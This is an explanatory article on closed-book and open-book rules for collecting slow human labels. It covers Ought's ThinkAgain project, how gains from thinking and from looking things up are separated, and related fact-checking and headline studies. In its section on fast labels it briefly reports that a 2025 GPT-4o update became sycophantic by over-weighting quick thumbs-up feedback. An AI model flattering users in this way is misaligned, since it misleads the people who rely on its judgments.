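# Closed-book and open-book rules for collecting slow human labels

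## What closed-book and open-book labeling are, and how their gains are separated

Closed-book and open-book labeling are two ways of collecting human judgments for machine learning. A label is the judgment a person attaches to an item, such as "false" for a news claim, and a system trained on many labeled items learns to judge unlabeled ones. Under a closed-book rule, labelers may use only the item shown and what they already know. Under an open-book rule, they may also search, read other sources or consult other people. The choice matters a good deal for judgments that take ten minutes or five hours, because the labeler has time to use a search engine, but hardly at all for those that take five seconds.

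In a 2012 interview, Mitt Romney said that as governor of Massachusetts he had not merely slowed the growth of the state's government but had cut it. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, an organisation that looks for ways to use machine learning in deliberation, introduces its subject with this claim. Anyone can quickly guess whether it is true, but a confident answer probably takes research. A reader with thirty seconds can rely only on a vague memory of Romney and some sense of how politicians talk about budgets. After ten minutes, the same reader may have noticed that "government" could mean spending, staff or the number of agencies, and may have found the state's budget figures if the rule allows looking things up.

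In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides about the same project, Evans illustrates how such a judgment might develop in a labeler called Alice. She puts the chance that Romney's claim is true at 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after 320 seconds and 25% after nine minutes. After long deliberation and research (Evans suggests five days), she puts it at 0%. The numbers don't show whether she changed her estimate because she thought harder about the same sentence or because she read something new.

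Her answer after 20 seconds is a fast label: a judgment given within seconds, before much thinking or any research. A slow label is a judgment given after extended work on the same item, which may include research. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) put the upper limit for fast judgments at roughly 30 seconds. They distinguish fast from slow judgments by the time taken and the use of outside information, not by the mental process. Their distinction therefore differs from the better-known one in psychology between System 1 (quick, automatic) and System 2 (slow, deliberate). The two overlap, but a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) attributes this objection to Keren and Schul. It also gives System 2 a typical duration of seconds to minutes, so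 a 30-second label can involve a fair amount of deliberate thought.

### Why predict slow labels from fast ones

Many judgments people would like to automate are slow. Evans and colleagues list a jury's verdict, a doctor's advice after a thorough examination, and a researcher's rating of a paper after a careful reading. Their fullest example is a student who wants recommendations of video lectures for a thesis. A recommendation system can easily learn from clicks and likes, which are mostly fast judgments, but the student would rather have the opinion of someone who had tracked down the lecturer's sources. Fast judgments match slow ones when a lecture is inaudible or off topic, but not when it sounds fine and is full of errors.

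Slow labels are too expensive to be the only training data. If finding the errors in one lecture takes five hours of fact-checking, nobody can pay for a million such labels. Fast labels cost orders of magnitude less, and websites gather some kinds for free. The proposal is therefore to collect many fast labels and a few slow ones, and to train a system to predict the slow ones. Evans and colleagues compare human thinking to an "anytime" algorithm, which can be stopped early and still give a usable answer. The fast answer already matches the slow one on very easy questions, and both may be near 50% on very hard ones. A system that learned to recognise such cases could do without slow labels for them.

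Training a system only on fast labels is also a worry. Evans describes an agent that takes whichever action a person would rate highest after thinking about it for days. He contrasts it with an agent that follows easily collected signals, such as quick judgments and advertising revenue. These signals correlate with slow judgments, so the second agent might do well at first, but Evans expects the signals and slow judgments to diverge as optimisation continues. A mild real case came in April 2025, when an update made the chatbot model GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals it trains on and wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is one company's account of one update. It fits the pattern Evans had in mind, but it does not show that slower ratings would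 have prevented the fault.

Ought gives another reason, distillation, which means training a fast system to predict the judgments of a slower and more capable process, such as a person with time and assistance. Predicting slow labels is the simplest version of that problem.

Expert labels are still slow to collect, even as models have improved. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on professional work from 44 occupations and had experts in each occupation compare the results without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so the team trained a model to predict the experts' preferences. The model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The team does not consider the model a full substitute for experts.

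### Four cells and two paths

An open-book slow label differs from a fast label in two ways at once, because the labeler has had more time and has also had access to more information. Separating the two contributions takes four conditions:

| | Closed book | Open book |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | FC | FO |
| Slow | SC | SO |

Each pair of letters stands for the average score of the labels collected in that cell. The score might be accuracy, the share of labels that match a reference label. A reference label is the judgment treated as correct for scoring, usually an expert's or a fact-checker's, and it can be wrong, as Evans concedes of the expert labels in his project. The score might also be discernment, the share of true items rated true minus the share of false items rated true. A labeler who calls everything false can score well on accuracy if most of the items are false, but gets zero on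 discernment.

The reasoning gain is the improvement that comes from more thinking while the available information stays the same: SC − FC. The information gain is the improvement that comes from access to new information while the time allowed stays the same: SO − SC. (Information theory has a quantity of the same name, which is something else.) The two add up to the whole improvement:

(SC − FC) + (SO − SC) = SO − FC

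These differences assume that the labeler gets time first and access second. The order could equally well be reversed. The information gain would then be FO − FC, measured at the fast speed, and the reasoning gain would be SO − FO, measured with the books open. These gains also satisfy the definitions and add up to SO − FC, but they may differ from the time-first figures.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the accuracies are as follows:

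| | Closed book | Open book | Gain from access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Slow | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Gain from time | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.18 in all |

On the time-first path, thinking earns 0.06 and information earns 0.12, so information looks twice as valuable as thinking. On the access-first path, information earns 0.03 and thinking earns 0.15, and thinking looks five times as valuable as information. Nobody has made an arithmetical mistake. The paths disagree by the interaction,

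SO − SC − FO + FC = 0.78 − 0.66 − 0.63 + 0.60 = 0.09

which is the amount by which access helps a slow labeler more than a fast one. Equally, it is the amount by which time helps a labeler with sources more than one without. In this example half of the total improvement of 0.18 appears only when a person has both the sources and the time to use them. Asking whether that half "really" comes from thinking or from information is a bit like asking which side of a rectangle is responsible for its area. One can split it down the middle, which gives thinking 0.105 and information 0.075, but this is a convention and no experiment could confirm it.

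The interaction can also be negative. Evans and colleagues let people search when judging politicians' claims in ThinkAgain, their web app for collecting judgments. They forbade it on estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, because a lookup would have made the questions trivial. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that estimators scored 0.60 fast and 0.75 slow without lookups, and 0.95 fast and 0.97 slow with them. The interaction is then −0.13. Thinking and looking up are substitutes here, because someone who has found the whale's weight has little left to think about. They are more likely to be complements for the political claims, since a budget table only helps someone who has time to read it.

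A project that collects only fast closed-book labels and slow open-book labels can report only the total gain, SO − FC. Adding the slow closed cell gives the separate gains from time and from sources when time is added first. The interaction stays unknown, so the project can't tell whether the gains would differ if sources were added first. Even the four-cell design needs the same items and comparable labelers in every cell. Using the same person in every cell would make the labelers comparable, but someone who has read the sources for an item can't go back to labeling it closed-book. At least some of the comparisons therefore have to be between different people.

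Even when the time allowed stays the same, a labeler who has ten minutes and a search engine spends some of those minutes searching instead of thinking. The difference SO − SC is therefore the value of the new information minus the value of the thinking that searching displaced, and it could be negative if the search went badly.

### The fast open cell

FO is the hardest of the four cells for researchers to fill, because in thirty seconds a labeler can barely type a query, choose a result and find the relevant paragraph. Evans gave the political claims longer time limits than the estimation questions for this reason. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report how fast people work when they may take longer. They had 475 people check single sentences written by an AI model, with online research permitted, and collected 25.2 ratings per hour of work, or a little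 under two and a half minutes per sentence. That average presumably includes sentences for which the rater did not search.

A thirty-second open-book label is therefore open-book mostly in name, because the labeler may search but has no time to do so. Using such labels is worse than leaving a gap in the table, because they distort the calculated gains. If fast labelers with permission to search behave like fast labelers without it, FO equals FC. On the access-first path, the gain from information is then zero and the gain from thinking is the entire improvement, while the interaction equals all of SO − SC. Someone who took those figures at face value would conclude that sources contribute nothing on their own, but the experiment would have shown only that people cannot search in thirty seconds.

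A fast label can still draw on new information if the searching is done beforehand. Under a supplied-evidence rule, the labeler may not search but receives a fixed set of sources chosen by someone else. The labeler then spends the thirty seconds reading, which works if the extract is short enough, such as the two relevant lines of the state budget. At least one experiment has compared giving raters links, having them do their own research, and allowing no research, all on the same news articles.

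*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) shows fairly clearly how short the extract has to be. In the study, people judged claims that others had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claim and got 59% right. Another also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs that a retrieval program could find, and got 73% right, at 2.53 minutes per claim. The paragraphs averaged 188 words, or nearly 1,900 words in total, so this group must have skimmed, with the help of highlighted keywords. They still took about five times as long as a fast label allows.

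The 14-point difference is close to an information gain, but it may also partly reflect time spent. No group had a time limit, so some groups may have spent longer than others. Within the group that saw paragraphs, time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.089), which might suggest that the extra time did little to improve accuracy. This evidence is weak because people also spend longer on the claims they find hardest. With 16 people in each group, the exact size of the gap is also uncertain.

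Si and colleagues also gave a third group something quicker to read, a short ChatGPT explanation that was based on the same paragraphs and included a verdict. These people took 1.01 minutes per claim and got 74% right overall. On claims where the explanation was wrong, their accuracy fell to 35%, below the 49% that people managed on those claims with no help. The model was GPT-3.5, and a current one would be wrong less often. But a person who repeats a supplied verdict has still not judged the evidence, so an experimenter who fills the fast open cell with machine-written conclusions measures trust in the machine.

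Jain and colleagues found a compatible result with a later system. Raters relied on it too much when it displayed explanations, labels and confidence, and more sensibly when it displayed only search results and quoted evidence. The raters could also search for themselves, so the study tested assistance within an open-book rule. As they gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping. Short quotations therefore seem safer to show labelers in the fast open cell, and the measured gain may depend on how experienced the labelers are.

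Supplied evidence can be incomplete because the person or program selecting it can miss things. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. Supplying evidence also removes from the comparison the labeler's skill at searching and the bad pages he or she would have found. An experimenter who provides a packet of quotations in FO and free search in SO therefore changes the source of the information as well as the time. Labelers at both speeds should receive the same packet so that the interaction can be interpreted.

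### What the rule does to a predictor

The labelers' rule affects how good the slow labels are and also how easily a developer can predict them. The predictor's target is the labeler's conclusion, even when that conclusion is wrong. Evans defends this choice by arguing that the slow judgments of ultimate interest depend partly on preferences, for which no true answer exists.

Let x be the item as the predictor receives it, here the text of Romney's claim, and let y be a labeler's slow label, a probability between 0 and 1. Evans and colleagues score a predictor by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between its predictions and the slow labels held back for testing. For a given x, the prediction with the least expected squared error is the mean of y given x, and the error that remains is the variance of y given x, written Var(y | x). More training data can bring a predictor's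 expected error closer to this variance but not below it.

Now let e stand for the evidence a labeler finds. A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the floor in two:

Var(y | x) = Var( E[y | x, e] | x ) + E[ Var(y | x, e) | x ]

The term before the plus sign is the variance due to the evidence, which is how much the average label shifts with what the labeler happened to find. The term after it is the leftover variance, which is how much labelers with the same claim and the same evidence still disagree because they weigh the evidence differently or attend to it unequally.

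An open-book rule adds variance due to the evidence, because a predictor that sees only the claim does not know which pages the labeler opened or what they contained. But the rule may also shrink the leftover variance, since people who have read the same budget table tend to stop guessing. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that half of the labelers find the table and answer 0.1 on average, while the other half find nothing useful and answer 0.6 on average, with a variance of 0.01 within each half. The evidence contributes 0.0625 and the leftover is 0.01, so the floor is 0.0725. The open-book rule has then made the label harder to predict if closed-book answers had a variance of 0.04, but easier if they had a variance of 0.09. Which effect is larger has to be measured, and it can differ from one kind of item to another.

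A large language model may, however, have already learned some of the facts that labelers had to look up, such as the Massachusetts budget, during training. It would still lack facts that are more recent than its training data or too obscure to appear in it, and it would not have a record of which labelers happened to find which facts. Letting the predictor search, or recording what the labelers read, would give it e as well. Evans and colleagues suggest recording people's use of web search in future work. Given e, only the leftover variance remains as the floor.

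The automated grader in *GDPval* is a clear example of the problem. It has no internet access, so Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that strictly require it, such as those that ask for music from the web. Together with other technical limits, this removes 12 of the 220 public tasks. Experts agree with each other 71% of the time, but such a grader could agree with them more often than that. Each expert's verdict is partly idiosyncratic, so a predictor that aimed at the middle of the experts' opinions would on average agree with a randomly chosen expert at least as often as a second expert does.

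A closed-book rule does not remove the variance due to the evidence. Labelers no longer search, but they still rely on memory, which plays the same part in the formula. One labeler may have lived in Massachusetts under Romney and remember something like the budget table, while another has never heard of him, and a predictor can't tell from the text of the claim which of them is answering. Unlike search results, memory stays with the labeler from item to item, so a predictor that knows who the labeler is and has seen their earlier answers can estimate some of it.

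The fast label should help here too. Under a closed-book rule, a person draws on the same memory after thirty seconds as after ten minutes, so the fast label already partly reflects what will determine the slow one. Under an open-book rule, the person gives the fast label before searching, so it cannot reflect what the search will find. Other things equal, fast labels should therefore predict closed-book slow labels better than open-book ones, and the gap should be largest on claims where research changes people's minds.

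## ThinkAgain: estimation without lookups, political claims with search

Evans, Stuhlmüller and their co-workers collected slow labels under both rules in a 2018 project, but they used a different game for each rule, so the project is not a clean test of that prediction. The project was a collaboration between Ought and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research institute at the University of Oxford, and its labelers played guessing games on the ThinkAgain site. The team ultimately advised others against using the dataset. The results are still worth examining, because simple calculations from the published errors show how good the labels were, which the team did not fully state.

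### Two games with different rules

In a Fermi comparison, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who often made estimates from very little data, players judge whether one quantity is smaller than another. Some comparisons need a single fact, such as whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. Others require multiplying unrelated quantities. One example is whether the population of Moscow, times the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15,000,000. Anyone who pictures the clock and knows that Moscow has at least a million inhabitants can see that the product is far more than 15,000,000. Players had to rely on memory and arithmetic because looking up the quantities would have made the game trivial.

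The political game used statements by American politicians and journalists that PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had already rated. One was Rob Portman's claim that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package passed. Players of this game could search the web from within the interface and read pages before answering.

| | Fermi comparisons | PolitiFact claims |
|---|---|---|
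| Rule | Closed book | Open book |
| Successive time periods | 15, 60 and 180 seconds | 30, 90 and 360 seconds |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Users | 619 | 594 |
| Distinct questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Questions per user | 12.9 on average, median 5 | 6.4 on average, median 5 |

Each player answered each question up to three times. In the Fermi game, the first answer was due after 15 seconds, and the player then had another 60 seconds and a further 180 seconds to revise it, for a total of four and a quarter minutes. The political game allowed eight minutes. Players could stop early, and the "slow" label might take less than 30 seconds on questions they found trivial or hopeless. The slow labels therefore come from players who had the extra time but did not necessarily use it.

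Players estimated the probability that each statement was true, choosing from 20 values. They tried to minimise the squared error (p − t)², where p is the answer and t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Answering 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Answering 0.5 gives 0.25 either way, so a player who knows nothing can score 0.25 by always answering 0.5.

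### Paid workers and the temptation to look things up

Before the main experiment, the team ran a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. According to Evans's slides, it recruited 250 workers for each game, screened out those who failed a standard reasoning task, and paid bonuses that depended on squared error. The workers answered each question four times, with up to 320 seconds for a Fermi comparison and 540 for a political claim.

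The main experiment used unpaid volunteers instead. In a footnote, Evans and colleagues explain that they found it hard to design a payment scheme for Mechanical Turk that would get workers to make a real effort, rather than answer 50% every time, without also encouraging them to look up the Fermi answers. A bonus for accuracy rewards effort, but it rewards looking up the answers even more. Without a bonus, the fastest way to finish is to answer 50% every time. An open-book rule removes half of the difficulty, because the bonus then pays for research that the experimenter wants anyway.

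The volunteers came through social media and wanted to improve their probabilistic judgment. Ought offered them feedback on their accuracy and on their calibration, which is whether the things they call 90% likely turn out true about 90% of the time. A volunteer who looks up the population of Moscow spoils that feedback, so offering it discourages cheating a little but doesn't rule it out.

The gains from extra time are easiest to see in the pilot. Accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest on Fermi comparisons, and from 56% to 65% on political claims. (Always giving the more common answer would have scored 51% and 52%.) Some unknown part of the 20-point rise on Fermi comparisons may come from forbidden searches rather than reasoning, because the longer periods also gave these paid workers more time to look things up.

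On the political claims, even the best fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds, and squared error tended to rise as people took longer. With more time, people became slightly more accurate, but their confidence rose faster. A person who is right 65% of the time and always puts 90% on the answer they prefer has an expected squared error of 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.81 = 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. In the Fermi game, squared error fell with time, but only among the more accurate users.

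### The cells that each game fills

Whether the quick political labels count as open-book depends on when the search tool appeared. In slides on the pilot, Evans describes the tool as present "at each point", which includes the first 20 seconds. For the main experiment, Evans and colleagues list it among the fixed parts of the screen, next to the countdown, and mention no delay. Players could therefore search from the first second, so the 30-second political labels belong in the fast open-book cell, although few people can have found much in that time.

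The Fermi game fills the two closed-book cells and the political game fills the two open-book ones. No question was asked under both rules, so the pilot accuracies can't show how access to search affects accuracy. Slow open-book accuracy was 14 points lower than slow closed-book accuracy (65% versus 79%), probably because the political claims were harder for these people than the estimation questions. The gain from time within each game is a fair comparison, since the same people answered the same questions.

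### Predicting the slow label

The machine-learning task was to predict what a particular person would say after the longest period. Evans and colleagues write h(q, u, t) for the judgment of user u on question q at time t, with t equal to 0, 1 or 2 for fast, medium and slow, and ĥ for an algorithm's prediction. With T as the set of question-user pairs held back for testing, the score is

(1/|T|) Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

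where the sum runs over the pairs in T.

The team had a slow label wherever it had a fast one, so it simulated a cheaper dataset of mostly fast labels by hiding some labels from the algorithm during training (masking). Light masking hid both the medium and slow labels for 60% of question-user pairs and just the slow label for another 30%, leaving slow labels for 10%. Heavy masking hid both for 90% and just the slow label for 7%, leaving slow labels for 3%.

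The team also hid some answers in a way that matters for interpreting the results. For every judgment in the test set, they removed the same person's medium judgment on that question from the training data, and removed the fast judgment with 80% probability, even in the condition called unmasked. So in roughly four out of five test cases, the algorithm had to predict a person's slow answer without seeing their fast or medium answer to the same question. It had only their answers to other questions and other people's answers to this one.

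The team tried several standard methods. Two come from collaborative filtering, the technique behind film recommendations, which predicts a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. To account for time, the team treated each person at each speed as a separate user, so one person's fast and slow judgments counted as coming from two users. K-nearest-neighbors predicts from the most similar users. Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives each user and each question a short list of numbers and predicts from how well the lists match. Neural collaborative filtering also learns such lists, but passes them through a neural network that outputs the whole sequence of judgments over time. A linear variant makes that sequence follow a straight line.

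The last method, hierarchical Bayesian linear regression, is more modest. It pools everyone's judgments on a question, ignores who made them, and fits how they move over time. These are the mean squared errors:

| | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, heavy | PolitiFact, unmasked | PolitiFact, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-nearest-neighbors | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
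| Linear neural | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
| Neural | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

The neural methods barely beat a constant guess on Fermi questions, although the team had expected them to do well. The regression, which uses neither the wording of the question nor the identity of the user, did best when it had all the slow labels. Two team members, Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, then tried to predict the slow judgments by hand from the same training data. Ought's July *Progress update* (2018) reports that they did about as well as the simple models and found the task very hard. This check was small and informal, but it counts against the idea that the data held a pattern that people could easily see but the algorithms missed.

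Without masking, the best method beats the constant guess by 0.040 on Fermi questions and 0.014 on political claims. With 97% of the slow labels masked, the best method still beats it by 0.026 and 0.010, about two thirds of the original margins. This supports the plan of buying mostly fast labels, but only weakly, because the fast and slow labels in this dataset were nearly the same, which made it easy to substitute one for the other.

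### How good the slow labels were

Evans and colleagues added two "clairvoyant" predictors that were given the true answers. The simpler one predicts that every player will state the truth with full confidence. Its error was 0.216 on Fermi questions and 0.242 on political claims, far worse than always guessing 50%. The other predicts people's average answer to true statements when a statement is true, and their average answer to false statements when it is false. Its errors were 0.111 and 0.112, respectively.

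The simple clairvoyant's error also measures how well the players did, because it is the average squared distance between a player's slow answer and the truth, which the players were trying to minimise. When FHI announced the project's results, it wrote that people gave better answers in both games when they had more time for thinking and research. In the political game, players who had up to eight minutes with a search engine still scored 0.242, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by typing 50% every time.

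Squared error punishes overconfidence heavily, so the labels may still have leaned the right way. Let c be the probability that a player puts on the correct answer. Then

(1 − c)² = (c − ½)² − (c − ½) + ¼

and the averages of two of these terms are already known. The left side averages 0.242 on political claims. The first term on the right is the squared distance of the answer from 50%, which averages 0.137, the error of the constant guess. The average of c is therefore 0.5 + 0.137 + 0.25 − 0.242 = 0.645. For Fermi comparisons the same sum gives 0.672. Players leaned towards the truth by about 15 points in one game and 17 in the other, with a lot of scatter around that.

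The labels can still be useful as targets for prediction, but the open-book slow labels here are a poor guide to what research can achieve. The pilot workers mostly used much less time than they were allowed, and the volunteers may well have done the same. Evans and colleagues don't report how often anyone used the search tool.

### Why the team rejected its own dataset

The team's first complaint was that fast and slow labels were too similar. Slow ones were significantly more accurate, but by less than the team had hoped. In the pilot, people seldom changed their minds, which Evans defined as crossing 50% between one period and the next. On political claims this happened 12%, 11% and 5% of the time at the three successive steps, so at most 28% of judgments ever crossed 50%. For Fermi comparisons the figures were 13%, 13% and 6%. Evans and colleagues recommend a task that needs more thinking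 and research, where each extra bit of work improves the answer slightly, because people are reluctant to keep working if they expect nothing from it.

The team also could not distinguish differences between users from noise. Collaborative filtering needs such differences, for example players who are good at science questions and bad at sport. The team ranked the Fermi players by their performance on a random half of the data and checked the ranking on the other half. It could not rule out that the best two thirds were all equally skilled, which is unsurprising given a median of five questions per person. The team proposes asking each person more questions, adding practice rounds and making the wording less ambiguous.

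The answer format added to the problem because slow answers to true statements mostly fell between 60% and 100%, a range in which squared error differs little from one answer to another. People gave answers of 95–100% on easy questions and 50–55% on very hard ones, and they were seldom confidently wrong. A written review or a choice among many categories would reveal more about the person but be harder to predict.

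Finally, the algorithms could not learn much from the questions themselves. Each game had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for a 2018 model to learn which kinds of claim people find hard. The team tried language models, but with so little data the models overfit, meaning they learned accidental features of the training examples. The team suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast labels to keep the cost down.

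Ought said in its July update that the project had taken about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time alone, for "relatively little scientific gain". It still considered the problem important but decided to wait until it could use data from its other project, factored cognition, which splits a hard question into small pieces for people who never see the whole question. Ought's *Progress update* (2018), from December, reports factored-cognition experiments on school reading-comprehension questions, typically with 90 seconds per piece. It reports no active machine-learning work.

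### Why 29% against 10% settles nothing

The constant guess has almost the same error in both games, 0.138 and 0.137, so the slow answers were about equally spread out around 50%. The closed-book Fermi labels were much easier to predict than the open-book political ones. The best unmasked error is 0.098 for Fermi comparisons, 29% lower than the constant guess, and 0.123 for political claims, 10% lower. Both percentages are calculated from the published errors.

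This is the direction one would expect if unseen search results make open-book labels harder to predict. The clairvoyants, which use only the truth and the average answers that go with it, lower the error by about a fifth in both games, so the slow labels were about equally tied to the truth. The regression did better than the clairvoyants on Fermi questions by using other people's judgments, but did worse on political claims. The games therefore differed in how much the other labels helped predict the slow ones, which gives the explanation some further support.

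But the games also differed in their questions, time limits and amount of data, and the amount of data may matter most. The regression pools judgments on the same question, and it had 7.8 judgments per Fermi comparison and 4.5 per political claim. At three judgments per person, that is about 2.6 people for each comparison and 1.5 for each claim. The method learns about one person from others who judged the same question, so it will struggle when half the claims have only one person. This alone might produce a gap like the one observed.

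The more specific prediction, that a person's fast label is more informative about their own slow label under closed-book rules, was hardly tested because the team hid most of those fast labels. Its table also lacks the natural baseline of copying the person's fast answer. Since the regression does not use the question as input, its errors don't show how much variance would remain for a predictor that did. A proper test would use the political claims and remove the search tool for half of the players, with the same time limits and number of judgments per claim.

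### Recording the steps, and a game about papers

Evans and colleagues suggested recording the steps of deliberation by logging people's web searches and having them make their reasoning explicit. The pilot interface already had a place for each, with a scratchpad for Fermi comparisons and a restricted version of Google for political claims. Evans hoped to predict slow judgments on new items that nobody had yet judged quickly, and thought that a model would need examples of how people get from a question to an answer. Researchers could also use the search log to check whether someone did any research before giving a label meant to be open-book.

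In ThinkAgain's third game, machine-learning researchers rated papers in their field by how useful they were for the rater's own research, not by whether a conference should accept them. Ought promised raters recommendations of papers they might like in return. Too few volunteers took part and the team abandoned the task, though it thought some variant was worth trying. That seems right, because nobody can look up how useful a paper is to them, which removes the temptation to look up answers that spoiled the paid Fermi game. The game would also have been the only one of the three about preferences.

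### Later attempts with language models

A current language model could read Portman's claim without any training on the 2018 data, which removes the obstacle that stopped the team. Ought has published the questions and human responses, so a rerun would take little work, but nobody appears to have reported one, though recent work addresses related problems.

One of them is predicting PolitiFact's verdicts. As Evans and colleagues point out, a verdict is an especially slow expert judgment, and the expert could clearly look things up. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna and Yan (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The standard models did poorly, and versions that reason at length before answering were hardly better. Web search brought only moderate gains, even though the fact-checks were available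 online. A system that retrieved PolitiFact summaries for the model raised macro F1, a score that gives each verdict category equal weight, by 233% on average. Such a summary presumably comes close to stating the verdict, so this gain may reflect reading more than judgment. The weak result for reasoning is more informative, because it suggests that the models did poorly on political claims mostly because they lacked facts.

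A model that got every verdict right would still not have solved the ThinkAgain problem. On political claims, the better clairvoyant, which had the true verdicts, had an error of 0.112, against 0.123 for the regression. The remaining error comes from what individual people believed, so a model needs information about those people to reduce it.

Language models have so far been poor at judging whether a single persuasive message changes a belief. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight models' judgments with human labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, and the models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases. They agreed with one another considerably more than with the people, so averaging several of them would probably not help much.

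Two other studies used deliberative polls, in which citizens answer a survey, receive balanced information, discuss it and answer again. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had five models play participants in America in One Room, a 2019 event with 526 registered voters. On questions about supporters of the opposing party, the real voters' hostility fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. After reading the briefing, GPT-5.1 became more hostile by 0.50, three models became less hostile by five to seven times as much as the voters, and one hardly changed. Unlike the models, the voters had also talked to each other, so the human figure does not measure the effect of the briefing alone.

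In a control condition in the same study, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both shifted by −0.75, more than three times the human change, even though the articles had no bearing on the questions. Anyone who compares a model's answers before and after it reads evidence needs a control like this before calling the difference an information gain.

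*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of information and discussion separately, using a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among real panel members who took a side, support for resuming rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and was 59.2% after a three-day deliberation session. The team built 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' first survey records and ran them on six models. Reading summaries of both sides lowered support in five of the six models, by up to 28 points. After simulated debate, a majority favored halting construction in all six. When the simulated citizens could see only their own earlier statements, the final shares differed from those after debate by at most nine points, so much of the change didn't depend on hearing from others.

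In one condition, Jang and colleagues told each simulated citizen how the real respondent had first answered. This comes closest to the original plan of predicting a slow label from a fast one. The final shares moved nearer to the real ones, mostly because the models took the side they were given. Copying every first answer would have done better, giving 57.0%, about two points from the real share, while the closest simulation was more than five points away. But a stable total can hide many people switching in opposite directions, and without public individual answers from the later surveys, readers can't check whether the models correctly identified who switched.

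## Judging headlines fast and then slowly, with nothing looked up

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked people to judge the same news headlines twice, first in a hurry and then at leisure, to see who changed their mind after thinking. Participants received no new material between the two answers, so the improvement is close to a pure reasoning gain, SC − FC. Unlike the ThinkAgain project, the study also had a group who answered only once, which shows how much a hurried first answer affects the second.

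### The two-response design

Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk judged 16 headlines taken from social media, half true and half false. Within each half, four headlines favoured the Democrats and four the Republicans. Participants answered yes or no to whether each headline accurately described a real event.

Participants had seven seconds to give their quick answer, the average time 104 people in an earlier test had needed to read a headline. While answering, they had to remember a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. Deliberation uses working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and remembering the dots fills part of it. Participants then saw the same headline again, without the dots or the deadline, and gave a final answer.

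A separate group saw each headline once and answered without the dots or a deadline. The team planned for 600 people in the two-answer condition and 400 in the one-answer condition, and recruited 1,012 in all.

The team had planned to discard quick answers from trials in which the participant got the dots wrong. But people who remembered the dots also did slightly better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Discarding those quick answers would have left a more reflective sample, so the team kept them. The results were much the same with or without them.

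### Belief in false headlines fell

Bago and colleagues analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which works in log-odds. If a share p of people call a headline accurate, its log-odds are L = ln(p / (1 − p)). The figure that matters is an interaction:

[L(true, final) − L(false, final)] − [L(true, quick) − L(false, quick)]

This is positive when people tell true headlines from false ones better in their final answers than in their quick ones. It is the reasoning gain in discernment, measured in log-odds instead of percentage points.

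In a pre-test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, the interaction was 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.65. In the main study, with political headlines, it was 0.36 (0.20 to 0.52), which means that the odds ratio between true and false headlines grew by a factor of about 1.4.

Nearly all of the change was in the false headlines. The coefficient for final answers compared with quick ones was −0.38. If false headlines are the model's baseline, which fits the written description of the results, the log-odds of believing a false headline fell by 0.38, while the log-odds of believing a true one fell by only 0.02. For illustration, if 30% of people believed a false headline at first, about 23% would believe it after reflection.

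### Anchoring on the quick answer

People who answered only once did better on the neutral headlines than people who gave a quick answer first, although they had only as much time as the others had for their final answers. The interaction between the two groups was 0.23 (0.04 to 0.41). Those who gave a quick answer first apparently stayed too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring.

Among political headlines, Bago and colleagues found anchoring only for discordant ones, which favour the party the participant opposes. The one-answer group believed false discordant headlines less, and true ones more, than the two-answer group did in its final answers. For concordant headlines, which favour the participant's own party, the groups did not differ in this way. The statistical support for this contrast is weak (0.19, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.37), and nobody predicted it. Anchoring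 in general has stronger support because it appeared in both samples.

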